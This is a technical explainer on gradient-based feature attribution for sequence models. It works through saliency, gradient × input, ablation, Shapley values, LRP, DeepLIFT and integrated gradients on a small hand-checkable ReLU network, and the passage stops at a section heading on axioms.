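# Feature attribution for sequence models: scoring inputs, layers and neurons with gradients

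## What attribution asks, and how a gradient can answer

Feature attribution methods explain one output of a machine-learning model by dividing responsibility for it among parts of the input or parts of the model. Each part receives a number, its attribution score. For example, if a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", scores for the five words would show how much each word contributed to the preference for "are". PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, the package page of one attribution library, gives the usual interpretation, in which a positive score means that the feature contributed to the prediction, a negative score means that it worked against the prediction, and zero means that it contributed nothing. The interpretation of zero is unreliable, as a later example of a network with two inputs will show.

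### From tokens to logits

A sequence model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. Recurrent networks, the older kind of sequence model, process these vectors one position at a time. Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes transformers in terms of a residual stream, which holds one vector for each token position. Each vector starts as the token's embedding, and every later block adds its output to it.

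Attention blocks and MLP blocks both add vectors to the stream. An attention block contains several attention heads, and each head takes a weighted sum over the vectors at the current and earlier positions, so this is where information moves from one token to another. An MLP block (also "feed-forward block") works on a single position. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the activations of its neurons. Each neuron then adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by its activation. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

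Each attention head assigns a weight to every token it draws on, but Bastings and Filippova (2020) argued in *The elephant in the interpretability room* against using these weights as attribution scores. A weight applies at one point in the computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other tokens. Most attribution methods instead account for the whole path from embedding to output.

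Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of an open-source attribution library, sorts the methods into three groups. Primary attribution scores each input feature's contribution to the model's output, such as how much "keys" added to the logit of "are". Layer attribution scores the contribution of every neuron in a chosen hidden layer to the output, and can show which neurons of the sixth MLP block raised the logit of "are". Neuron attribution scores each input feature's contribution to the activation of one hidden neuron. If a neuron in that block is active on plural subjects, neuron attribution can show which of the five words activated it. In *Captum*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) describe the layer and neuron versions as mostly slight modifications of the primary ones.

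### Target and baseline

An attribution method explains a single number, called the target. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens returns 50,000 logits, and a word that raises one of them may lower another, so "contribution to the output" is undefined until someone picks a number. Ferrando and colleagues note that logits and probabilities are the common choices. The target can also be the difference between two logits. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses such differences to explain why a model preferred one word over another, such as "are" over "is". In neuron attribution, the target is the neuron's activation.

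The method also needs a baseline to compare the input with. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for an input x relative to a baseline input x′. It justifies the baseline by noting that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the supposed cause. A network has no natural way to take in a missing token, because every position must hold some vector, so the baseline supplies one. This may be a vector of zeros, an average over the data, or the embedding of a special mask token. Many methods aim for completeness, meaning that the scores should add up to the target at the input minus the target at the baseline.

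Changing the baseline changes the scores even when the model and input stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). If the baseline is (0, 0), neither feature has any effect without the other, and each gets a score of ½. If it is (1, 0), only the second feature differs from the baseline, so it gets the full score of 1. Both sets of scores are correct, because they compare the input with different baselines.

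### A network small enough to check by hand

The methods in the following sections are easier to compare on one example. Two tokens have embeddings of a single number each, x₁ and x₂. They feed two hidden neurons and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

F = h₁ − h₂

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). At the baseline, h₁, h₂ and F are all 0. At the input, h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and F = 1, so there is 1 unit of output to share out.

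Between the two points, F rises with x₁ + x₂ until the sum reaches 1. After that, h₂ cancels every increase in h₁, so F stays flat. A sentiment classifier might behave like this on a review containing both "superb" and "wonderful", where either word alone is enough for the full score. The idea comes from *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which uses a two-input example that also levels off when the sum reaches 1.

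### Slopes, and how one backward pass finds them all

The derivative ∂F/∂x₁ is the slope of F in the direction of x₁, or how fast F changes per unit of x₁ when x₁ changes very slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all inputs. It describes the function at and immediately around one point.

Backpropagation computes the gradient with the chain rule, starting from the output. On the worked network it goes as follows. A forward pass computes h₁, h₂ and F and stores the values. The backward pass begins at F. Since F = h₁ − h₂, the slope of F with respect to h₁ is 1 and with respect to h₂ it is −1. At (1, 1) both neurons receive positive sums, so each ReLU passes changes through at slope 1. The input x₁ can affect F through either neuron, and the chain rule adds the two routes:

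∂F/∂x₁ = (1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) = 0

The same sum gives 0 for x₂.

The backward pass calculated the slopes for the hidden neurons, 1 and −1, as a step toward the slopes for the inputs, and it does the same in networks of any size. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, describes the procedure as attaching to every intermediate variable the sensitivity of the output to that variable. The backward pass used for primary attribution therefore also gives the slopes for layer attribution. For neuron attribution, the pass starts from the chosen neuron instead of F. Starting from h₂, it gives a slope of 1 for each of the two tokens.

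According to the survey, computing a full gradient typically takes two to three times as many operations as evaluating the function itself, and always less than six times as many. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the multiple as "often about 4 to 5". The multiple stays roughly constant as inputs are added, which matters more than its exact value. In a benchmark in the survey that used a physics formula with 50 variables, backpropagation took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the formula once, while estimating the same gradient by nudging the variables numerically took 28.63 times as long. Backpropagation uses more memory, however, because it has to keep the stored values from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

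### From a slope to a contribution

An output's slope with respect to an input is different from that input's contribution to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a linear model of capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10. If someone puts 1,000 into the first investment and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 to the final capital and the second contributes 100. Ancona and colleagues call the slopes local attributions, which help an investor decide where to put more money. They call the products of slope and amount invested global attributions, which show how much of the final capital came from each investment.

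In a linear model, slope times value is exactly the contribution. A neural network is not linear, but the first-order Taylor estimate treats it as if it were, by extending the slope at the input in a straight line back to the baseline:

F(x) − F(x′) ≈ Σᵢ (∂F/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)

Each term of the sum can serve as the score of one feature. If the baseline is all zeros, each term is the derivative times the feature's value, a method called gradient × input. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists this method as needing no baseline. Users don't have to supply one in the code, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the formula implicitly uses a baseline of zero.

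The estimate's accuracy depends on how close the function is to linear between the two points. In the worked network at (0.2, 0.3), h₂ is still 0 and both slopes are 1, so the scores are 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to exactly F = 0.5. At (1, 1) both slopes are 0, so both scores are 0, even though F is 1 unit above its baseline value. The estimate applies the zero slope at (1, 1) all the way back to the baseline, so it misses the increase in F along the way.

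### One score for a whole embedding

The tokens of a real model have long embeddings, so the gradient holds hundreds or thousands of derivatives for each token, and someone has to reduce them to one number. Write eₖ for the k-th entry of a token's embedding and gₖ for the derivative of the target with respect to it. There are two usual reductions:

sum of products: Σₖ gₖeₖ

norm: Σₖ |gₖ| (the L1 norm) or √(Σₖ gₖ²) (the L2 norm)

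The sum of products is the gradient × input score for the whole token. The norm does not use the embedding's values and measures only how strongly the target would respond to a small change in them. The two scores can differ widely. For a token with embedding (3, 0) and derivatives (0, 4), the norm is 4 and the sum of products is 0. The target is very sensitive to the second entry, but that entry is 0 in this token's embedding, so the linear estimate attributes nothing to the token.

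Bastings and Filippova call what the norm measures sensitivity and what the products measure saliency. These terms are not standard, and Captum's "Saliency" method returns the plain gradient, which is sensitivity in their terms. The norm also differs from the products in that it is never negative, so it cannot distinguish a word that pushed toward "are" from one that pushed against it. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) used the L2 norm to measure the absolute size of each token's contribution to a hidden vector, and described the product as the natural choice for explaining whether an input supported or opposed a decision.

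Norms are still used for language models. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) includes a comparison method that scores each passage of a prompt by summing the L1 norms of its tokens.

### Scores without gradients

The most direct alternative is to remove a feature and run the model again. Single-token ablation (occlusion, in some papers) replaces one token's embedding with the baseline and records how far the target falls:

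score of token i = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ set to its baseline value)

On the worked network, removing the first token gives the input (0, 1). Then h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and F is still 1, so the first token scores 0. Removing only the second token also leaves F at 1. Ablation therefore returns (0, 0), the same as gradient × input. Shrikumar and colleagues used their version of the network to criticize both families of method for this. Removing both tokens, however, takes F from 1 to 0. Either token alone is enough to keep F at 1, so a token can score 0 here and still have a part in the output. Removing one token at a time cannot reveal this.

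Removing tokens in groups would catch this case, but it requires choosing how many to remove at once. Ancona and colleagues found that this choice strongly affects the results of ablation on images, where only large grey patches brought out the main subject of the picture. Bastings and Filippova describe another weakness of ablation, which is that an input with parts removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and the target may drop for that reason alone.

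Shapley values deal with stand-ins by considering every order in which the tokens could arrive. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start from the baseline, switch the tokens to their real values one after another, and credit each token with the change in F at the moment it arrives. Then average each token's credit over all orders. For n tokens,

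φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ over orders [F(tokens before i, and i) − F(tokens before i)]

where the tokens not listed stay at the baseline. The worked network has two orders. If the first token arrives first, F goes from 0 to 1 and then stays there, so the credits are (1, 0). In the other order they are (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which adds up to the full 1 and treats the two interchangeable tokens alike.

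The intermediate inputs are still mixtures of real and baseline tokens, so the concern about unfamiliar inputs still applies, as Sundararajan and colleagues observe. LIME, a related method, runs the model on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the results, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores.

In practice, these methods differ mainly in how many passes they make through the model. Ablation takes one forward pass for the intact input and one for each token. Exact Shapley values take far more. By Captum's count they need n × n! passes, as if every order were run from start to finish. Sarpong and Commey count 2ⁿ, because many orders go through the same sets of tokens and each set needs only one pass. Even at 2ⁿ passes, they consider exact evaluation generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. The practical alternative is to sample some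 orders at random, which takes about n passes per order. LIME takes one pass for each altered copy.

| Method | Scores on the worked network | Passes for n tokens | Passes for 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (0, 0) | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Single-token ablation | (0, 0) | n + 1 forward | 21 |
| Shapley values, exact | (0.5, 0.5) | 2ⁿ forward | 1,048,576 |
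| Shapley values, 100 sampled orders | close to (0.5, 0.5) | about 100n forward | about 2,000 |

For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, ablating one token at a time takes 1,001 forward passes, and sampling 100 token orders takes about 100,000. Computing the gradient still takes only one forward pass and one backward pass.

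## 2013 to 2017: the plain gradient, and the first repairs

The gradient came into wide use as an importance score through image classification. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, looked for the pixels of a photograph that most influenced the score of a given class. They started from a linear model, in which the size of each pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network has no such fixed weights, so they approximated it around the given image with a first-order Taylor expansion and used the slopes in place of the weights. The score of pixel i is the absolute value of its slope,

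saliency of i = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

where S is the class score. A colour pixel has three slopes, one for each colour channel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three absolute values. They called the resulting picture a saliency map. A high value marks a pixel where a very small change would move the class score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

Simonyan and colleagues tested this in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, in which a program has to draw a box around the object. Their network had learned from 1.2 million images with class labels but no object positions. They took the pixels in the top 5% of the saliency map as samples of the object and those in the bottom 30% as samples of the background. A colour segmentation algorithm then extended the two samples to the whole image. With five guesses allowed, the method missed the object in 46.4% of test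 images, while the winning entry missed it in 29.9%. The method still did better than the team's entry from the year before, which had an error of 50.0% even though it had learned from object positions. So large gradients tend to fall on the object. The result is weaker evidence of how much each pixel contributed, because the segmentation step filled in parts of the object that the map had missed.

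### Gradients on words

Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas brought the technique to text in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014). The lower level of their network turned the words of each sentence into a vector, and the upper level combined these vectors to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. To score the parts of a review, they flipped the network's predicted label, computed the loss (how far the prediction is from a given label) against the flipped label, and differentiated that loss.

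Denil and colleagues wanted one derivative per word, but backpropagation normally gives one per entry of the word's embedding. A network looks up an embedding by multiplying its embedding table by a vector that has a 1 at the word's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere, so they differentiated with respect to that 1. By the chain rule, the result is Σₖ gₖeₖ, the sum of products from the previous section. They used its absolute value, which is in effect gradient × input without the sign. They scored sentences in the same way, with the sentence vector in place of the word embedding.

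The reviews had no labels showing which sentences were important, so Denil and colleagues trained a second, much simpler classifier on full reviews and tested it on extracts. It classified 83.04% of reviews correctly when given the full text and 82.84% when given only the top-scoring fifth of the sentences. Its accuracy was 79.70% with a fifth chosen by a simpler method based on word embeddings, 73.20% with a random fifth, and 68.62% with the first and last sentences, a common shortcut for summaries. The top-scoring sentences therefore held nearly all the sentiment information that the second classifier could use. Because the test used a different model, it cannot show whether the original network relied on those sentences.

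Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) used the plain absolute gradient in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They trained a standard recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM to classify the sentiment of sentences. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates, which multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1 to control how much of it passes. The bidirectional version reads the sentence in both directions. Each word had an embedding of 60 numbers, and Li and colleagues drew all 60 absolute slopes as a row of coloured cells.

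For "I hate the movie", "hate" had the highest saliency in all three networks. Saliency was more concentrated on that word in the LSTM than in the standard network, and in the bidirectional LSTM the other words had almost none. "Hate" still stood out in the longer sentence "I hate the movie that I saw last night".

For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the standard network's saliency was all in the second clause, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave it only "though the plot is interesting", it confidently classified that as positive. The first clause must therefore have made the prediction negative, but its saliency was close to zero. Li and colleagues concluded that first derivatives are a rough approximation that may fail when the network is highly nonlinear.

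The same caution applies to their other experiment, on a network trained to read a sentence and then reproduce it word by word. When the network was about to produce "hate", saliency was highest around "hate" in the input. This link weakened later in the sentence. Just before the network produced "boring", saliency was higher for the words it had just produced, "plot" and "is", than for "boring" in the input. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the network was relying less on the input and more on the usual order of words. That may be right, but they had also found low saliency for a clause that decided the prediction.

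Saliency has no sign, so readers have to decide for themselves whether a word raised or lowered the score. *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) used absolute gradients on a classifier of requests between Wikipedia editors. In a request with "please" and "could you", most of the saliency fell on "help". The paper suggests that asking for help reduces social distance, but the heatmap would look the same if "help" had made the request seem less polite.

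### Gradient × input and the constant term

Multiplying the gradient by the input restores the sign. Ancona and colleagues trace this method, gradient × input, to *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an early preprint on DeepLIFT from Shrikumar's group, and write that it was first meant to sharpen attribution maps. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as a comparison method for finding important components of language models, with the activations from a second prompt as the baseline.

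In a linear model without a constant term, F = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the slope for each feature is its weight. Each feature's score is wᵢxᵢ, and the scores add up to F. If the model also has a constant b, the scores add up to F − b, because b is not assigned to any feature.

This matters for neural networks because a ReLU network is linear in pieces. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. In the worked network at (1, 1), both neurons are on, and the formula reduces to

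F = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 0·x₁ + 0·x₂ + 1

Both slopes are 0, so saliency gives (0, 0), as gradient × input did, and the constant accounts for the entire output. Before h₂ switches on, the formula is F = x₁ + x₂, with no constant. The apparent lack of response at (1, 1) therefore also comes from how the formula divides the output among its terms, since the output has moved from the terms containing tokens to the constant.

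If no neuron in a ReLU network has a bias term, none of the network's linear pieces has a constant term either, so the gradient × input scores always add up to the output F. How they divide F among the tokens can still be misleading, as an example below shows.

Shrikumar and colleagues give another example of a constant causing a problem for gradient × input. A single neuron computes y = ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, the output and the score are both 0. At x = 10.1, the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so x gets a score of 10.1 and the constant gets −10. A tiny change in x near 10 can therefore move its score from 0 to about 10 while the output barely changes.

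### LRP: dividing up the output itself

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts its backward pass with the value of the output, where backpropagation starts with a slope. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call the quantity that moves backward relevance. The output neuron begins with relevance F(x), each neuron divides its relevance among its own inputs, and the process continues down to the tokens or pixels. Their central requirement is conservation, meaning that every layer holds the same total:

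F(x) = Σ R (last hidden layer) = … = Σ R (input layer)

Conservation alone is a weak requirement, as Bach and colleagues point out. For example, f = 3x₁ − x₂ equals 2 at (1, 1). A rule that divides this 2 in proportion to each term's absolute size gives scores of 1.5 and 0.5. These scores sum to 2, but x₂ gets a positive score even though it lowers the output. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can meet, and propose rules that also take the terms' signs into account.

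Their basic rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input added to it. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and connects to neuron k with weight wᵢₖ, it receives

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where h runs over all inputs of k. The relevance of neuron i is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. In the example above this gives 3 and −1. The rule uses only activations and weights, so it also works for activation functions that have no derivative.

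The division fails when the contributions cancel. Suppose a neuron with relevance 1 has two inputs that contribute 1 and −0.99. Their sum is 0.01, and the shares become 100 and −99. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ))

Here zₖ is the neuron's total input, including its constant bₖ. With ε = 0.1, the shares shrink to about 9.1 and −9. They are more stable, but they now add up to only 0.09 instead of 1, so conservation no longer holds. In practice ε is usually much smaller.

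Bach and colleagues introduce the basic rule with neurons that have no constant. When there is one, the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse treats it as one more input, which takes its own share. On the worked network at (1, 1), with ε small enough to ignore, the steps are:

1. F = 1 is the sum of 2 from h₁ and −1 from h₂, so h₁ gets relevance 2 and h₂ gets −1.
2. The two tokens contributed 1 each to the sum of 2 in h₁. Each gets 2 × 1/2 = 1.
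3. The sum in h₂ is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Each token gets −1 × 1/1 = −1, and the constant gets −1 × (−1)/1 = 1.

Each token ends with 1 − 1 = 0, so LRP returns (0, 0). The total is still 1, but all of it goes to the constant inside h₂. The result depends on how the rule treats that constant. If the constant received no share, each token would get −½ from h₂ and end with ½.

*What is relevant in a text document?* soon applied LRP to text, using a convolutional network and a simpler classifier based on word counts. Recurrent networks were harder because LRP's basic rule divides a sum among its terms, while their gates multiply one activation by another. Arras, Montavon and colleagues adapted LRP to LSTMs in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017). According to Ancona and colleagues, this required using a different rule for products and avoiding certain activation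 functions. The new rule also needed custom code because it no longer fitted into ordinary backpropagation.

### DeepLIFT: dividing up the difference

Shrikumar's group introduced DeepLIFT in the 2016 preprint and developed it further in 2017. The method explains the difference between the output and its value at a baseline, which they call the reference. They run the network once on the input and once on the reference, and record every activation both times. If Δ is the difference between the two runs, the contributions C of the inputs must add up to ΔF, the difference in the target, which is the same requirement as completeness under a different name.

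DeepLIFT carries these contributions backward with multipliers. The multiplier from x to a later neuron t is

m(x → t) = C(x → t) / Δx

This resembles a derivative, except that it covers the full distance from the reference to the input, while a derivative covers an infinitely small step. Multipliers follow the same chain rule as derivatives, so one backward pass can compute them all. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is its weight. For a nonlinear function of a single input, such as ReLU, the Rescale rule uses the ratio of the two differences:

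m = Δ(output of the function) / Δ(input of the function)

If the function's input is almost the same in both runs, the division becomes unstable, so the method uses the ordinary derivative instead.

On the worked network, with (0, 0) as the reference:

| | Reference run | Input run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum inside h₁ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| h₁ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum inside h₂ | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| h₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
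| F | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The multiplier for the ReLU in h₁ is 2/2 = 1, and for the ReLU in h₂ it is 1/2. The chain rule adds the two routes from the first token to F:

m(x₁ → F) = (1 × 1) + (½ × −1) = ½

The first token moved from 0 to 1, so its contribution is ½ × 1 = ½. The second token gets the same, and the scores (0.5, 0.5) add up to 1. The constant −1 is present in both runs, so it cancels in the difference and receives no score. The same thing happens in the neuron with the threshold at 10, where DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.1 at x = 10.1, which equals the output.

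The Rescale rule also has a weakness, which Shrikumar and colleagues show with the minimum of two numbers. A ReLU network can compute it as min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (3, 2) the output is 2. Rescale and gradient × input both give the scores (0, 2), even though raising only one of the numbers from 0 leaves the output at 0. A second rule, RevealCancel, handles positive and negative contributions separately. It averages the effect of adding the positive part with and without the negative part, and does the same for the negative part. The resulting scores are (1, 1), which match the Shapley values.

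Shrikumar and colleagues compared these rules in two experiments. In the first, they used the scores to choose up to 157 pixels to erase from a handwritten digit to make the network mistake, for example, an 8 for a 3. RevealCancel did better than Rescale and the other methods. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a path from the baseline, did about as well as gradient × input, which Shrikumar and colleagues took as a sign that saturation was uncommon in that network. This experiment suggests that the flaw that motivated DeepLIFT, though easy to construct by hand, may have little effect in a trained model.

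The second experiment used artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters with copies of two known patterns, GATA1 and TAL1, inserted into them, so the letters that ought to matter were known in advance. The network had separate outputs for "GATA1 present", "TAL1 present" and "both present". Gradient × input showed the threshold problem, with scores that jumped once a match reached a certain strength and then hardly distinguished good matches from better ones. The "both present" output depends on two patterns at once, much as a minimum depends on both its inputs. For this output, gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale all sometimes gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU on the way back, gave TAL1 positive scores for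 "GATA1 present", where it should have had none.

### One backward pass, different slopes

By 2017 there were several backward methods with different formulas and different justifications. Ancona and colleagues showed that many of them differ in only one place. In the ordinary chain rule, each route from an input to the output contributes the product of the weights along it and the slopes f′(z) of the nonlinear functions it passes through, where z is the input to the function. Ancona and colleagues replaced f′(z) with some other number g and left the rest of the chain rule alone. Epsilon-LRP is then the input times this modified derivative. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is the difference between input and baseline times a modified derivative with another choice of g. Here z̄ stands for the value of z in the baseline run:

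| Method | g | g in h₁ | g in h₂ | Score of each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Epsilon-LRP | f(z) / z | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | 1 | ½ | ½ |

In the worked network, each token's score is the g of h₁ minus the g of h₂, so the methods disagree only because of one number in the table. Programmers could also now get epsilon-LRP or DeepLIFT from standard software by overriding the derivative of the activation function in a few lines of code.

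The table also shows why LRP and gradient × input agreed. For a ReLU, f(z)/z and the slope are both 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Epsilon-LRP therefore equals gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs, provided ε is negligible and constants receive their share of relevance. Shrikumar's group and Kindermans and colleagues had both shown this in 2016. Sarpong and Commey state the result for ReLU networks without constants, but the proof by Ancona and colleagues doesn't need that restriction.

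With other activation functions, the two methods give different results. The function tanh, common in recurrent networks, levels off near 1. At z = 3 its slope is about 0.01, but f(z)/z is about 0.33, the average slope between 0 and 3. LRP can therefore pass relevance through a saturated tanh neuron even though the gradient there is almost zero. For the sigmoid function, which equals 0.5 at z = 0, f(z)/z becomes very large near zero. At z = 0.01 it is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. In the experiments of Ancona and colleagues, epsilon-LRP failed to give meaningful scores for networks with sigmoids.

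LRP and DeepLIFT agree under narrower conditions. The baseline must be zero, the network must have no constants, and its activation functions must return 0 at 0. Every neuron then has a value of 0 in the baseline run, and the two formulas for g become the same. The worked network has constants, so it doesn't meet these conditions.

The framework also excludes products of activations, so it does not cover the gates of an LSTM. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), which equals 1 at (2, 1). If the backward pass uses the ordinary derivative for the product, as the public DeepLIFT code did for operations with several inputs, each feature gets a score of 1. The scores add up to 2 instead of 1, so DeepLIFT loses completeness, which it was designed to satisfy.

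To compare the methods on real networks, Ancona and colleagues defined a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every group of n features, the group's scores add up to the fall in the output when all n are set to zero. They proved that no method in their comparison can satisfy this for every n unless the model behaves linearly, in which case all the methods give the same scores. In the worked network, removing either token alone leaves F unchanged, so Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0. Removing both tokens lowers F by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires scores that add up to 1, such as (0.5, 0.5), and no two scores can meet both requirements.

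Real networks fall between these extremes, so Ancona and colleagues tested how well the summed scores matched the changes in output. For about a thousand inputs per dataset, they removed 100 random feature groups of each size and correlated each group's summed score with the resulting change. The tests covered image classifiers with four activation functions and two sentiment classifiers for film reviews. Single-feature ablation was best for very small groups but became steadily worse as the groups grew. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP did better than ablation on larger groups. Except on the LSTM, DeepLIFT was usually so close to integrated gradients that Ancona and colleagues recommended it as a faster substitute. On Inception V3, the largest image network in the study, all the gradient-based methods poorly predicted whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

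The two sentiment classifiers, an LSTM and a shallow network with a single hidden layer, both had an accuracy of 87.3%. On the shallow network, all the methods gave equivalent scores, and the correlation was near its maximum for almost every group size. Ancona and colleagues concluded that this network treated each word's contribution as independent, much like a linear model. On such a classifier, even the plain product of gradient and input is nearly exact, so comparing methods on it cannot show which would fail on a more complicated network.

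## 2017: integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Gradient × input fails on the worked network because it uses the slope only at the input, where the output has already levelled off. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope over all the points between the baseline and the input, so it includes the stretch where the output was still rising. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 with the formula

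IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. The integral is the average slope of F with respect to feature i along that line. Multiplying it by the feature's change from baseline to input gives the feature's contribution, as in the first-order Taylor estimate. In a language model, each feature is one entry of a token's embedding, and the token's score is the sum of its entries' contributions.

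"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives an example with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient × input gives a score of 0. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the line from the baseline, x = 0, to x = 2. The slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in the output.

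### Why the scores add up

IG satisfies completeness, and the proof is short:

1. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output a fraction α of the way along the line. Then g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x).
2. As α grows, each feature moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ. By the chain rule, g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ, with the slopes taken at that point.
3. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the integral of g′ from 0 to 1 equals g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side of step 2 term by term gives the IG scores, so Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′).

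The same proof works for any reasonably smooth path from the baseline to the input, so completeness gives no reason to prefer the straight line. The scores have the same total for every such path, but different paths can divide that total differently.

The proof requires the slopes to exist at almost every point on the path. A ReLU network has kinks where a neuron switches on or off, but a path normally crosses them at isolated points, which do not affect the integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an exception. For F = max(x₁, x₂), the entire path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) lies on the kink, so IG is undefined.

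Software will still return numbers for this case. A network can compute the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and common libraries define the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0, which gives the scores (0, 1). The equivalent formula ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ gives (1, 0). Few real inputs lie exactly on a kink like this, but inputs close to it have a related problem. IG assigns the whole output to the first feature at (1, 0.99) and to the second at (0.99, 1). *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that in networks with ReLU or max functions there may be no fixed limit on how far the scores move per unit of change in the input.

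### The algorithm and its cost

In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over m points:

1. Choose a baseline and a number of steps m.
2. For k = 1, …, m, compute the point x′ + (k/m)(x − x′).
3. Run a forward and a backward pass at each point to get the slopes.
4. For each feature, average the m slopes and multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
5. Add up the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the two are too far apart, increase m and start again.

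Some programs take the midpoint of each step instead of its end. On the worked network with baseline (0, 0), four midpoints give:

| α | x₁ + x₂ | Slope for each token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.375 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.625 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.875 | 1.75 | 0 |

The average slope is 0.5 and each token moves a distance of 1, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5). They match the Shapley values and the DeepLIFT scores.

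The check in step 5 catches sums that are too coarse. With five steps and the slope measured at the end of each, the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Each token gets 0.4, and the total of 0.8 falls short of F(x) − F(x′) by 0.2. With 101 steps, the gap shrinks to about 0.01. A small gap means the attributions add up to nearly the right total, but numerical errors on individual tokens can cancel, and the baseline may still be a poor choice.

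Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of the number of tokens. For a 1,000-token prompt, IG with 50 steps takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes, far fewer than single-token ablation or sampled Shapley values require.

### The axioms

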